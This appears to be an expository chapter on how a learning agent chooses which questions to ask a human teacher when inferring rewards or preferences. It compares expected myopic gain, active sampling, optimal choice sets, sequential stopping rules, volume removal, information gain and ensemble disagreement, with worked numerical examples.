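A robot that acts over many steps chooses a policy rather than a single option, and one answer may change many of its later actions. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010) showed how to value a question in this case. The measure is myopic because it treats each question as the last one the robot can ask. At first, it was applied only to direct questions about a reward or the probabilities of an action's results. In 2011, Cohn and colleagues extended it to *action queries*, which ask the teacher what she would do in a given state and are more natural for people to answer.

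For a question about state *s*, the gain from hearing that the teacher would take action *a*, and the expected gain from asking, are

Gain(a) = V(new policy | a) − V(old policy | a)

EMG(s) = Σ P(a) × Gain(a)

The old policy is the best one under the agent's current belief, and the new policy is the best one under the belief it holds after the answer. V is a policy's expected long-term value from the agent's current state, calculated with the updated belief.

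In 2010, Cohn and colleagues defined the gain from an answer as the new policy's value minus the old policy's value, both judged after the answer. Subtracting the value the old policy had before the answer may seem more natural, but they rejected this because an answer can bring bad news. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that A is better than B, and a teacher who errs 10 per cent of the time says "B". The agent's belief falls to 50–50 and its expected utility falls from 9 to 5. The simpler definition would count this as a loss of 4, although the answer only showed the agent that its position was worse than it had thought. Under their definition, the gain is zero, because A is still as good a choice as B. Cohn later showed that both definitions give the same figure when averaged over all the possible answers, so they recommend the same questions.

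To calculate P(a) and to update its belief after each answer, the agent uses Ramachandran and Amir's Boltzmann model, with the long-term value of each action in the exponent. (Cohn and colleagues write α for β.)

The agent then has to find the best policy for each updated belief, which could be very slow with thousands of possible reward functions. But the best policy depends only on the mean rewards, just as the best single option depends only on the mean utilities. So for each belief, the agent can average the reward functions, weighting each by its probability, and plan once using the average.

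This shortcut requires the agent to average the rewards themselves, not the numbers that describe them, such as a goal's position. Suppose a goal is equally likely to be at the left or the right end of a corridor. The average reward function puts half the goal's reward at each end, which is right for planning. Averaging the two positions would put the full reward in the middle, where the goal never is. The shortcut is exact when the agent is unsure only about rewards. If it is unsure what its actions will do, planning on the average is generally an approximation, unless the agent can never return to a state it has left.

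Even with the shortcut, the agent must solve a separate planning problem for every possible answer to every question it considers. In a world with 441 states and four actions, that makes 1,764 planning problems to choose one question.

The 2010 experiments tested whether the predicted gain matched the real one. In one small problem, the agent took two steps and ended in one of four states, two of which gave rewards of 0.4 and 1 while the others gave none. The agent was given the rewards but was equally uncertain about how reliably each action led to its intended state. It could ask for the exact probabilities of one action. Expected Myopic Gain chose to ask about an action in the intermediate state that could lead to the reward of 1, where a better decision would increase the expected reward most.

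The method predicted a gain of 0.0212 for this question. The average gain over simulated environments was 0.0202, compared with 0.0137 for a question chosen at random. When the agent unexpectedly received one more piece of information after its question, the question added only 0.0164, and with two more pieces it added 0.0121. The prediction was too high in these cases because the method assumes that the agent will learn nothing further. The simulated teachers in these tests always answered correctly.

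### Active Sampling

*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) introduced a rule that takes less computation. Under this rule, called *Active Sampling*, the agent asks about the state in which it is least sure which action is best. Each possible reward function implies an optimal policy, so the agent's belief about rewards also gives it a belief about the best action in every state. The method measures the uncertainty in this belief by its *entropy*, which is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all the possibilities are equally likely.

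Each optimal policy takes a given action in a given state with some probability, usually 0 or 1 but possibly in between if several actions tie for best. Active Sampling divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and calculates how likely this probability is to fall in each. It then calculates the entropy of that distribution for each available action, averages the entropies, and queries the teacher about the state with the highest average.

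If A and B in the running example were two actions in the same state, the 60–40 belief would have an entropy of 0.97 bits. The entropy is the same whether the stakes are 10 or 1, and whether the teacher errs 10 or 45 per cent of the time. Active Sampling therefore gives the same rating to the question worth 3 and the question worth nothing. It uses a Boltzmann model of the teacher to interpret her answers, but not to predict them when it chooses a question. It also ignores how likely the agent is to reach the state it asks about.

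The rule can still save many questions. In a grid of 15 by 15 squares with a single goal in an unknown place, Lopes and colleagues found that Active Sampling needed about a third as many answers as asking at random to learn an equally good policy. It had no apparent advantage in a smaller grid where every square had its own unrelated reward. Knowing what the teacher would do in one square of that grid gives little information about the others, so no choice of questions can help much.

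Cohn gives a theoretical reason why the rule should work. He proves that the agent's expected loss from not knowing the true reward function is at most

(1 − e^(−H)) × N × (V_max − V_min)

where H is the highest entropy of the best action in any state, N is the number of possible reward functions, and the last factor is the largest possible difference in value. The loss must therefore vanish once the agent is certain of the best action everywhere. Before that point, the bound is too loose to justify much. With 2,500 reward functions, H has to fall below about 0.0004 before the bound rules out even the largest possible loss. Researchers have nevertheless continued to choose demonstrations by how informative they are, as Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) do in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

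### The two methods in Puddle World

In 2011, Cohn and colleagues compared Expected Myopic Gain with Active Sampling and random questions in *Puddle World*, a test problem that Lopes and colleagues had also used. The agent starts in the corner of a 21 by 21 grid and can move in four directions. The grid has two centres, each either a goal that spreads reward over the squares around it or a puddle that spreads penalty, with less effect further away. Each centre can be of either type and lie in any of 25 places, which gives 2,500 possible reward functions. The agent initially treats all of them as equally likely and can ask up to five questions.

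After each question, the researchers measured the *policy loss*, or how much less long-term value the agent's policy earned than the teacher's under the true reward function. They repeated the experiment with four discount factors, since the discount factor determines how much weight the agent should give to distant parts of the grid.

| Discount factor | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Expected Myopic Gain compared with Active Sampling |
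|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Almost zero | Better throughout; Active Sampling did about as well as random questions |
| 0.9 | 35% | Better on questions 1 to 4 |
| 0.99 | 90% | Better on the first question, worse on questions 4 and 5 |
| 0.999 | 99% | Better again |

Expected Myopic Gain did best on the first question at every discount factor, as expected, because it is designed to choose the best single question. Its later results depended on whether it could identify the part of the grid that mattered. With a discount factor of 0.2, a reward three steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of its full value, so only questions about squares near the start are worth much. Active Sampling asked about uncertain squares regardless of their distance from the start. However, the losses in this case were tiny, at less than 0.001.

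Cohn and his co-authors expected the advantage to fade as the discount factor rose. It did at 0.99, but to their surprise it returned at 0.999. They found that Expected Myopic Gain concentrated its questions on the area around the goal. At that discount factor, staying forever on a square with a reward of 1 per step is worth about 1,000, so finding the best square to stay on matters far more than avoiding a puddle on the way. Active Sampling's questions did not favour the goal area over the puddle.

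At 0.99, neither the journey nor the destination clearly mattered more, and Active Sampling, which spread its questions more evenly, did better in the end. This is consistent with the theory, because choosing the best single question each time may not produce the best set of five.

The simulated teacher in Puddle World always named an optimal action, although the agent's model allowed for mistakes. These results are therefore about where to ask for feedback rather than how to cope with a teacher's errors.

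### Driving with limited time to think

In the second test problem, the agent steers a car left, right or straight ahead on a motorway, among other cars moving at different speeds. The agent knows that driving on the shoulder carries a penalty of 0.2 per step, but it has to learn how much the teacher minds collisions, tailgating and trailing behind another car. There are 1,000 possible combinations of these preferences. The agent asks all its questions before it starts to drive, so it estimates their value by averaging over possible starting positions.

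The simulated teacher here was a driving policy trained on the true reward function, and it was often suboptimal. To allow for this, the researchers set β to 40, which still assumes a quite reliable teacher. If two actions differ in long-term value by 0.2, the agent's model gives the teacher only about a 0.03 per cent chance of choosing the worse one. The teacher's mistakes came from imperfect learning rather than the random noise the model assumes, so this was a harder test than Puddle World, though it still involved no people.

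The motorway has infinitely many states, so each method had to choose from a random sample of questions, which made speed important. Active Sampling could rate a question about 200 times faster because it did not have to plan for each possible answer. It found better questions when the agent had less than about 3 seconds to choose one. With more time, Expected Myopic Gain found better ones.

A hybrid method used Active Sampling to rank 16 random questions, then evaluated them in order with Expected Myopic Gain until time ran out. For a single question, it did at least as well as either method alone at every time limit. This makes sense because a question can be valuable only if the agent is unsure of the answer. Active Sampling can quickly discard questions with predictable answers, and Expected Myopic Gain can then find the one whose answer matters most.

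In a longer test, the agent asked up to seven questions, with about 2 seconds to choose each one. Active Sampling picked the best of 400 candidates, while Expected Myopic Gain had time to compare only two and did worse. The hybrid narrowed 16 candidates down to two for Expected Myopic Gain to compare, and it beat both methods with about 4 per cent more computation. When Expected Myopic Gain had twice the time, it could compare four candidates and beat all of these except the hybrid on the first two questions. Expected Myopic Gain and the hybrid kept improving with more candidates, but Active Sampling did not. It chose questions with less certain answers, but these questions were apparently no more useful for driving.

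## Finding the most valuable question and deciding when to stop

An agent that can estimate the value of a question still has to search for a good one to ask. A catalogue of 506 options contains 127,765 pairs that it could ask the teacher to compare. Choice queries make this search much easier, because a good set of options to ask about is often also a good set to offer. The agent must also decide when further answers would no longer help enough to justify asking, which is harder than estimating the value of the next answer.

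### Offering a set and asking about it

An agent can offer the teacher a set of options and use her pick in two ways. It can give her the option she picks, as an online shop does with a shortlist. Viappiani and Boutilier call the value of this the *expected utility of selection*. The agent can instead treat her pick only as evidence, update its belief and then choose from everything available. The value of this is the question's expected posterior utility.

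Value as an offer = Σ P(she picks x) × EU(x | she picks x)

Value as a question = Σ P(she picks x) × max EU(y | she picks x)

Each sum runs over the options *x* in the set, and the maximum is over all available options *y*. The second value is never lower than the first, because the agent can always hand over the option she picked. The expected utility gain is the second value minus the value of deciding now.

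An example that Viappiani and Boutilier take from Price and Messinger shows how much the two values can differ. A shop sells four laptops. The customer is either a video editor, who cares only about speed, or a business traveller, who cares only about battery life, and the shop thinks the two are equally likely.

| Laptop | Speed | Battery life | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
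| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |

If the customer makes no mistakes, the six possible pairs have these values:

| Pair | Value as an offer | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 |

Any pair works as a question, because the customer's choice reveals which type she is and the shop can then sell her laptop 1 or laptop 4. As an offer, laptops 2 and 3 are the worst pair, although they have the highest expected utilities individually. Many recommendation systems still show the options with the highest individual scores, which would be the best offer only if customers picked from the list at random.

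### Why the best offer is also the best question

In 2010, Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, for a single question to a teacher who makes no mistakes, the best set of *k* options to offer is also a best set of *k* options to ask about. In that case, a shop does not have to choose between showing options the customer would like to buy and showing options from which it would learn the most.

The proof uses a procedure that improves a set by replacing each option with the decision that would be best for the agent if the teacher picked that option. For example, if the set is laptops 2 and 3, a customer who picks laptop 2 must be a video editor, so the agent replaces laptop 2 with laptop 1. It replaces laptop 3 with laptop 4 in the same way.

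Offering the teacher the new set is worth at least as much as asking her about the old set. When the agent asks about the old set, it gives her the replacement that goes with her answer. If it instead lets her choose from all the replacements, a teacher who makes no mistakes will choose one that is at least as good for her.

Now let S be any set of *k* options, S′ its improved version and S* the best set to offer. Then

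question value of S ≤ offer value of S′ ≤ offer value of S* ≤ question value of S*

The first step follows from the improvement argument, the second holds because S* is the best offer, and the third holds because no set is worth less as a question than as an offer. So no set is worth more than S* as a question. S′ may have fewer than *k* options, since two answers can lead to the same decision, but the agent can add options to reach *k* without lowering its value, because a perfect chooser ignores options she likes less.

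The converse does not hold. Laptops 2 and 3 are as good a question as any pair but a poor offer.

Behavioural decision scientists often criticize asking people about imaginary options. The theorem shows that an agent never needs to do this, because some set of real options is at least as informative. It also shows that once the teacher has answered the best question, the option she picked is the agent's best decision. She can therefore take that option and leave whenever she likes, and the agent doesn't need separate phases for questioning and recommending.

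Viappiani and Boutilier also prove a version for agents that have only a set of utility functions the teacher might have, with no probabilities over them. Such an agent tries to minimize the most it could lose by not choosing her best option. This version does not directly allow for mistaken answers.

### What the teacher's mistakes change

With constant error, the theorem holds in a slightly weaker form, in which the best offer of *at most k* options is also the best question of *at most k* options. The words "at most" matter because each extra option now gives the teacher another wrong answer to pick. Suppose the customer picks each inferior laptop 10 per cent of the time. Laptops 1 and 4 are then worth 0.905, both as an offer and as a question. Adding laptop 2, which neither type of customer wants most, lowers both values to 0.86. So if an agent improves a set and ends up with fewer options,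 adding options to restore its size can make it worse.

With logistic choice, the best offer is only close to the best question. How close depends on how much her mistakes can cost when she picks from an offered set. If two options differ in utility by *z*, the expected loss is the size of a mistake multiplied by its probability:

Loss(z) = z / (1 + exp(βz))

When *z* is small, mistakes are common but cheap. When it is large, they are expensive but rare. The loss is therefore highest somewhere in between. Writing *t* for βz and setting the derivative to zero gives

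1 + exp(t) = t × exp(t), or (t − 1) × exp(t) = 1

which holds at *t* ≈ 1.278. Substituting the first form into the loss gives z / (t × exp(t)), which equals exp(−t)/β. By the second form this is (t − 1)/β, or about 0.278/β. At that point the teacher errs about 22 per cent of the time.

This matches the bound in Viappiani and Boutilier, who write it as W(1/e)/β and round it to 0.279/β. Here W is the Lambert function, and W(y) is the solution *w* of w × exp(w) = y. For *k* options, their bound is W((k − 1)/e)/β, which is about 0.46/β for three options and 1.1/β for ten. The bound holds whatever the agent believes about the teacher, because an average of losses cannot exceed the largest possible loss.

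The approximate theorem follows from improving the best question as before. If the teacher chose from the improved set without mistakes, its value as an offer would be at least the original set's value as a question. Her mistakes reduce this value by at most the bound. The best offer's value is therefore within the bound of the best question's, and the best offer is worth at least as much when the agent uses it as a question.

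The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how much there is to gain. With β = 0.22, the teacher errs 10 per cent of the time when the stakes are 10, and the bound for a pair is about 1.27. The question in the running example was worth 3, so the guarantee rules out some bad questions but is still loose.

In a noisier case, the bound rules out almost nothing. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with five options whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. With β = 1, asking about the best pair to offer gains 0.005, while asking the best question gains 0.020. The difference is far below the bound of 0.28, but an agent that asked about its best offer would get only a quarter of the available gain. The best question includes the option with the lowest expected utility. That option is a poor one to offer, but it differs sharply from the other option in the pair, and a Boltzmann-rational teacher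 answers more reliably when the options are far apart. With β = 10, one pair is again both the best offer and the best question, with a gain of 0.112.

Noise can make some questions more informative. Suppose the agent knows that the teacher prefers coffee to tea but not by how much. A perfect chooser would always answer "coffee", so the agent would learn nothing. A Boltzmann-rational teacher will sometimes say "tea", and more often if her preference is weak, so the agent can learn from her answers how strong it is. However, Viappiani and Boutilier show that the best question to a logistic teacher is never worth more than the best question to a perfect one.

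### Searching for the best set

The agent has to search all the available options for the best decision after each possible answer when it values a set as a question, but it needs only the expected utility of the option picked when it values the set as an offer. The theorem therefore lets the agent use a faster search, though that search still has to go through every possible set.

*Greedy search* avoids this by building the set one option at a time. It starts with the option that has the highest expected utility and repeatedly adds whichever option raises the value of the offer most. In the laptop example, it starts with laptop 2 or 3 and adds 4 or 1, which gives an offer worth 0.8 instead of the possible 1. If the teacher makes no mistakes, a greedy pair is always worth at least 75 per cent of the best pair, and a greedy set of any size is worth at least 63 per cent of the best set of that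 size. The proof relies on diminishing returns, which means that an option never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. Diminishing returns also save time, because an option's earlier contribution is an upper limit on its later one, so the agent can skip options whose earlier contribution was already too low to beat the best option found so far.

These percentages apply to total utility, not to the gain from asking. An agent that already expects 8 out of a possible 10 has 80 per cent of the total before it asks anything. With constant error, adding options can reduce a set's value, so the guarantee falls to about 37 per cent on average for a randomized version of the search. With logistic choice, returns do not always diminish, so Viappiani and Boutilier search as if the teacher were perfect and subtract their bound from the guarantee. They found no advantage in searching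 with the logistic model itself.

*Query iteration* turns the improvement step from the proof into an algorithm. The agent starts with some set of options, replaces each option with the decision that would be best if the teacher chose it, and repeats until the value of the offer stops rising. In the laptop example, one step turns any pair into the best pair. Query iteration has no comparable guarantee, because it can stop at a set that is not the best but that the step cannot improve. The worst such set contains only the agent's current favourite, which makes the question useless. To avoid this, the agent can start with its favourite and add the best options for utility functions drawn at random from its belief.

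In 2011, Viappiani and Boutilier reported these computing times for one question:

| Method | 187 options | 506 options |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search for the best question | 1,815 seconds | 2 weeks |
| Exact search for the best offer | 405 seconds | 2 days |
| Greedy search | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Query iteration | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

Their 2020 article gives much shorter times for exact search. Finding the best pair to offer took 2.6 seconds with 187 options and 41 seconds with 506, and finding the best three out of 187 took 98 seconds. Query iteration took about a hundredth of a second in all these cases. The 2011 table does not state the size of the sets, so the times are not directly comparable, but the order of the methods is the same in both.

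The fast methods also chose good questions. In a database of 187 student rentals, with simulated users who made no mistakes, greedy search did almost as well as exact search and found the best flat after roughly 10 to 15 pairwise comparisons. When logistic users chose from sets of three, greedy search needed about 5 questions with β at 20 and 12 with β at 5. On Boston housing data with noisier answers, greedy search settled on the wrong house in a few runs, while query iteration did well. The simulated agent started with the correct distribution of utility functions, which a real system would have to estimate.

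Even query iteration has to calculate the expected utility of every option for each possible answer, which is too slow for a live conversation about millions of products. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe each option as a list of numerical attributes and let the agent change those numbers freely, including to combinations that no real product has. The agent can then improve a question step by step with the gradient methods used to train neural networks.

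The result is usually a set of products that do not exist. Replacing each with the most similar real product can make the question useless, because the real products may differ only in irrelevant ways. Vendrov and colleagues instead apply the improvement step once, which yields real options and does not reduce the question's value if the teacher always chooses the option they prefer. They also adapt the method to partial comparisons, such as "truck or coupé?", since few people want to compare two cars on dozens of attributes.

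### Other kinds of question

An agent could also ask about something other than its options. A self-driving car choosing between a toll road and a free one could ask "Which road should I take?" or "Would you rather arrive ten minutes earlier or save a dollar?" Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014), in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, prove that no question with *k* possible answers has a higher expected gain than the best question of the form "Which of these *k* decisions is best?" The agent therefore only needs to consider questions of the first kind.

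For any question with *k* answers, the argument again replaces each answer with the agent's best decision after hearing it. The agent then asks the teacher which of these decisions is best. She will pick one at least as good as the one the agent would have chosen from her original answer.

This assumes she can compare decisions without error, and people often cannot. The driver may know exactly what ten minutes are worth to her but not which road will be faster. In the running example, a question she gets wrong 10 per cent of the time is worth 3, while a direct comparison she gets wrong 30 per cent of the time is worth only 1. The theorem is a good reason to consider comparisons of decisions first, but an agent should ask about something simpler if the teacher can answer it more reliably.

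The result also fails when the agent can ask several questions. Suppose there are four options, all preference orders are equally likely, and only the teacher's favourite is worth much, say 10. Two pairwise comparisons can eliminate at most two options, so the agent's best plan is to compare A with B and then the winner with C. This finds her favourite three times in four, for an expected value of 7.5. If the agent instead asks "Is your favourite among A and B, or among C and D?" and then compares the two options in the group she picks, it always finds her favourite and gets 10.

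Cohn and colleagues prove that such questions about sets of decisions are always enough. A plan of *n* questions with *k* answers each can distinguish at most kⁿ cases, so it cannot beat one question with kⁿ answers. The best question with that many answers asks the teacher to pick the best of kⁿ decisions. The agent can split these decisions into *k* equal groups, ask which group contains the best one, and split that group again until one decision remains. For three yes-or-no questions, it would first find the best eight decisions to offer, for instance by greedy search.

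Any equal split gives the same gain in theory, so the agent can choose groups that make sense to people, such as hot and cold drinks. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are hard to answer without such groups. Their proof also assumes that the teacher answers without error. If she gets the first question wrong, the agent leaves her favourite out of every later question.

### Stopping too early

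An agent that stops asking when no single question seems worthwhile can stop too early, because two answers can be valuable together even when neither is worth anything alone. The rule in *Value of Information* amounts to stopping this way if the agent values each question on its own. Vendrov and colleagues likewise suggest using the myopic gain to judge when to stop.

Suppose the agent is 80 per cent sure that A is better than B, the better option is worth 10 and the other nothing, and the teacher errs 25 per cent of the time. Choosing A now has an expected value of 8. If the teacher says B is better, the probability that A is better falls from 80 to 57 per cent, so the agent still picks A. Since one answer cannot change its decision, asking one question has no value, and a myopic agent, which looks only one question ahead, never asks.

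If she says "B" twice and her errors are independent, the probability of B rises to 69 per cent and the agent switches to B. The probability that she says "B" twice and is right is 0.2 × 0.75² = 0.1125, and the probability that she says it twice and is wrong is 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.05. The two questions together are therefore worth 10 × (0.1125 − 0.05) = 0.625.

If the first answer is "A", no second answer could change the agent's choice, so it can stop. It needs to ask again only if the first answer is "B", which has probability 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35, so it asks 1.35 questions on average for the same gain. The plan is worth following if each question subtracts less than 0.625/1.35, or about 0.46, from that gain.

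This is still not the best plan. If the teacher says "B" and then "A", the two answers cancel and the agent is back at 80–20. The penalty for the questions already asked applies whatever the agent does next, so if the plan was worth starting the first time, it is worth starting again. The agent need not stop after two answers of "B" either, since it would still be wrong 31 per cent of the time. The table compares several plans with a penalty of 0.3 per question.

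| Plan | Average number of questions | Expected gain | Gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask once | 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Always ask twice | 2 | 0.625 | 0.025 |
| Ask again only if the first answer is "B" | 1.35 | 0.625 | 0.22 |
| Ask until "A" is one answer ahead or "B" is four ahead | 2.47 | 1.27 | 0.53 |

The last plan is the best one given this penalty for asking. It is lopsided because the agent starts out favouring A and so needs little evidence to choose A but a lot to choose B.

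With a fixed price per question and a correct model of the teacher, the myopic rule can stop too early but never too late. If one question is worth more than its price, asking it and then deciding is better than deciding now. Looking two questions ahead would solve this example, but not every case. With a belief of 95–5 and the same error rate, the agent needs three answers of "B" before it switches, so two questions are worth nothing.

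### Planning a whole sequence

Boutilier's 2002 paper addressed the general problem by modelling elicitation as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model for acting over time when the agent cannot directly see the state. The hidden state is the teacher's utility function, which does not change. At each step the agent either asks a question, incurs a penalty for asking and observes the answer, or makes its final decision and receives that decision's utility.

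The value of a belief *b* is then the better of deciding and asking:

V(b) = max { max EU(x | b), max [−c(q) + Σ P(r | q, b) × V(b after r)] }

Here c(q) is the price of question *q*, the sum runs over its possible answers *r*, and the second inner maximum is over questions. V also appears on the right because the value of an answer includes the value of any questions the agent might ask afterwards. The myopic rule leaves this out and assumes that the agent will decide immediately after the answer.

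In the example with a price of 0.3, deciding immediately after a first "B" is worth 5.71, while continuing with the best plan is worth 8.09. A myopic agent uses 5.71 and concludes the first question is not worth asking.

That example is easy to solve exactly, because the agent's beliefs depend only on how far one answer is ahead. In most problems, each answer to each question leads to a different belief. With 506 options, there are 127,765 pairs to ask about and two possible answers for each, which gives 255,530 combinations of first question and answer, and about 17 quadrillion sequences of three. Boutilier's version is harder still because the utilities and some of the questions vary continuously, as in "Would you accept a 12 per cent risk?" Methods that require a finite number of states and actions therefore do not apply. He instead described beliefs with a few parameters and used gradient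 methods to adjust the questions.

The usual shortcut is to choose the best single question, update the belief after the answer and then choose again. Cohn and colleagues note that this has strong guarantees in some settings, but that even the best single question can be difficult to find. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant also makes a new decision at every turn. Deciding again each turn lets an agent use earlier answers, but it doesn't help if a myopic calculation has already ruled out the first question.

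People may also take a while to reply, and a robot has to act in the meantime. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, assign a single value to a question and a plan for what to do while waiting. That value is the reward the robot expects to earn while it waits, plus the long-term value of the situation it will be in when the answer arrives, minus a penalty for asking. In their test problem, a robot assembles a machine from components without knowing exactly which types its user wants.

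The choice of question and the waiting plan affect each other. A question about a component is worth little if the robot fits that component before the reply comes. While it waits, the robot may do better to start on parts of the machine that the reply will not affect. Cohn and colleagues therefore compute the best waiting plan for each possible question and choose the best combination of question and plan.

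To save time, the method groups answers that would leave the robot with similar average rewards and plans only once for each group. If two beliefs give average rewards that differ by at most *d* in any situation, the best achievable long-term values differ by at most d/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a difference of 0.01 in reward can change the value by at most 0.1. The method still treats each question as if it were the last, and it assumes that the user answers truthfully, however long she takes.

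## Measures of informativeness used in place of utility gain

Even with shortcuts like these, most systems that learn from human feedback never calculate a question's utility gain, because they would have to solve a new planning problem for each possible answer. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose each question from a pool of 150,000 pairs of clips of simulated robots. Each pair has two possible answers, so an exact calculation would need 300,000 policies to choose one question, and they train a single policy for a million steps. For a language model, the agent would have to fine-tune the model once for every possible answer.

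Developers also often collect feedback before they know which decisions it will inform. A reward model trained on one set of prompts may later score replies to very different prompts, so there is no fixed list of options to choose from.

Researchers usually rate a question by how much the agent should learn about the teacher's utility function from the answer. These measures require no planning, but they don't account for how the agent will use the answer.

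### Volume removal

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to driving. It modelled the reward as a weighted sum of features, so every candidate reward function is a point in a space of possible weights. If the teacher makes no mistakes, her choice between two trajectories rules out the points on one side of a boundary. The best question is then the one whose boundary cuts the space in half.

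A noisy teacher's answer rules nothing out, but when the agent multiplies each candidate's probability by P(answer | *u*), the total falls from 1 to P(answer) before rescaling. The volume removed is the difference, 1 − P(answer). A cautious agent rates a question by the answer that would remove least:

Volume removal(question) = min [1 − P(answer)] = 1 − max P(answer)

With *k* options, a question can score at most 1 − 1/k, which it does when all its answers are equally likely. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of steps their method needs to converge. In simulated driving, it found the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or could not construct new trajectories to ask about. They also tested it with real people.

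The weakness is that the score depends only on how unpredictable the answer is, whatever the reason. Suppose the agent shows the teacher the same trajectory twice. A Boltzmann-rational teacher picks each copy with probability

exp(βu) / (exp(βu) + exp(βu)) = 1/2

whatever the utility *u* is. Both answers are equally likely, so the question gets the top score of 0.5. But the answer multiplies every candidate's probability by the same factor of one half, and rescaling restores them all. The agent has removed half the volume and learned nothing.

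A designer can forbid identical options, but nearly the same problem arises when options are almost identical or when the teacher likes them almost equally under every candidate function.

### Expected information gain

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, observed that a robot that simply tries to reduce its own uncertainty may ask questions that people find very hard to answer. They proposed weighing how much the robot would learn from a correct answer against how confidently the person could give one. *Expected information gain* does both:

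Information gain(question) = H(answer) − Σ P(u) H(answer | u)

H is entropy, measured in bits. H(answer) is the agent's uncertainty about what the teacher will say. H(answer | *u*) is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew her utility function was *u*, since she might still make a mistake. The sum averages this remaining uncertainty over the candidate utility functions.

If the two options are identical, the agent is completely unsure which one the teacher will pick, so H(answer) is 1 bit. It would be just as unsure if it knew the teacher's utility function, so the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Now suppose half the candidate teachers would pick the first option 95 per cent of the time and the other half would pick it 5 per cent of the time. The agent is again completely unsure of the answer, but each candidate would find the question easy. Knowing which candidate is the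 teacher would leave 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so the information gain is 0.71 bits. Volume removal rates the two questions equally.

The table returns to the running example, in which A is better with probability 0.6 and the better option is worth 10.

| Teacher's error rate | Utility gain | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.40 | 0.97 bits |
| 10% | 3 | 0.42 | 0.51 bits |
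| 30% | 1 | 0.46 | 0.11 bits |
| 45% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.007 bits |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Volume removal goes up as the teacher makes more mistakes, because her answer becomes harder to predict. Information gain falls, as utility gain does, but is still slightly positive at an error rate of 45 per cent, when no single answer could change the agent's choice. If the better option in the second row is worth 1 instead of 10, the utility gain drops to 0.3 but the information gain stays at 0.51 bits.

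The formula measures how much the entropy of the agent's belief should fall, but calculating it from the answers is easier. There may be infinitely many utility functions, whereas a comparison has only two answers. The agent draws *M* utility functions from its belief and estimates the information gain as

(1/M) Σ Σ P(answer | uᵢ) log₂ [P(answer | uᵢ) / P̄(answer)]

The sums run over the answers and the sampled functions, and P̄(answer) is the average of P(answer | uᵢ) over the sample. With 100 sampled functions, evaluating each comparison requires summing 200 terms but no planning.

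Drawing the sample is the hard part. Zhou and Biyik credit the 2019 work with showing that learning with information gain takes fewer answers than learning with rival criteria, but note that the work was restricted to simple reward functions, such as weighted sums of features. A neural network has too many parameters for the same sampling methods.

### One bit of information and no utility

Suppose an agent serves drinks to a teacher who makes no mistakes. It knows that she normally values coffee at 10. It also knows that she values one of tea and cocoa at 6 and the other at 2, but thinks each is equally likely to be the one she prefers. There is also a 5 per cent chance that her doctor has told her to avoid coffee, in which case coffee would be worth −50 to her.

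The question "Tea or cocoa?" provides 1 bit of information, the most any question with two answers can provide. But it has no utility gain. Coffee has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, so the agent serves coffee whichever drink she names.

The question "Are you avoiding coffee?" provides only 0.29 bits of information, because the agent is already fairly sure of the answer. If she says yes, the agent serves tea or cocoa, with an average utility of 4, and otherwise it serves coffee. Asking raises the agent's expected utility from 7 to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7, a gain of 2.7. An agent that maximizes information gain would still ask about tea and cocoa first.

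Information gain does put a ceiling on utility gain. When the agent's belief changes, an option's expected utility can change by at most its range, *R*, multiplied by the total variation distance between the old and new beliefs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance, which gives

Utility gain ≤ R × √(0.35 × information gain in bits)

In the running example with a 10 per cent error rate, R is 10 and the ceiling is about 4.2, while the actual gain is 3. An agent can therefore safely discard questions that provide almost no information, as long as no option's value varies enormously. But the gain has no corresponding minimum, so a question with a high score may not be worth asking.

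*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* treats reward functions as equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour, for instance by ranking the options identically, and measures only how well the agent can tell the groups of equivalent functions apart. If reward functions are grouped only by which drink the agent would serve, the preference between tea and cocoa doesn't count when coffee is the best choice. The designer still has to decide which differences in behaviour matter.

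### Disagreement within an ensemble

Christiano and colleagues needed a method for neural networks in their 2017 experiments. They trained several reward models, called an *ensemble*, on different random selections of the comparisons collected so far. Each model predicted which of two clips the person would prefer, and the agent asked about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If a share *p* of the models predicts that the first clip will win, the variance is

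Disagreement = p(1 − p)

which is highest, at 0.25, when the models split evenly.

They called this a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. They wrote that they would ideally have chosen questions by the expected value of information, but left that to future work.

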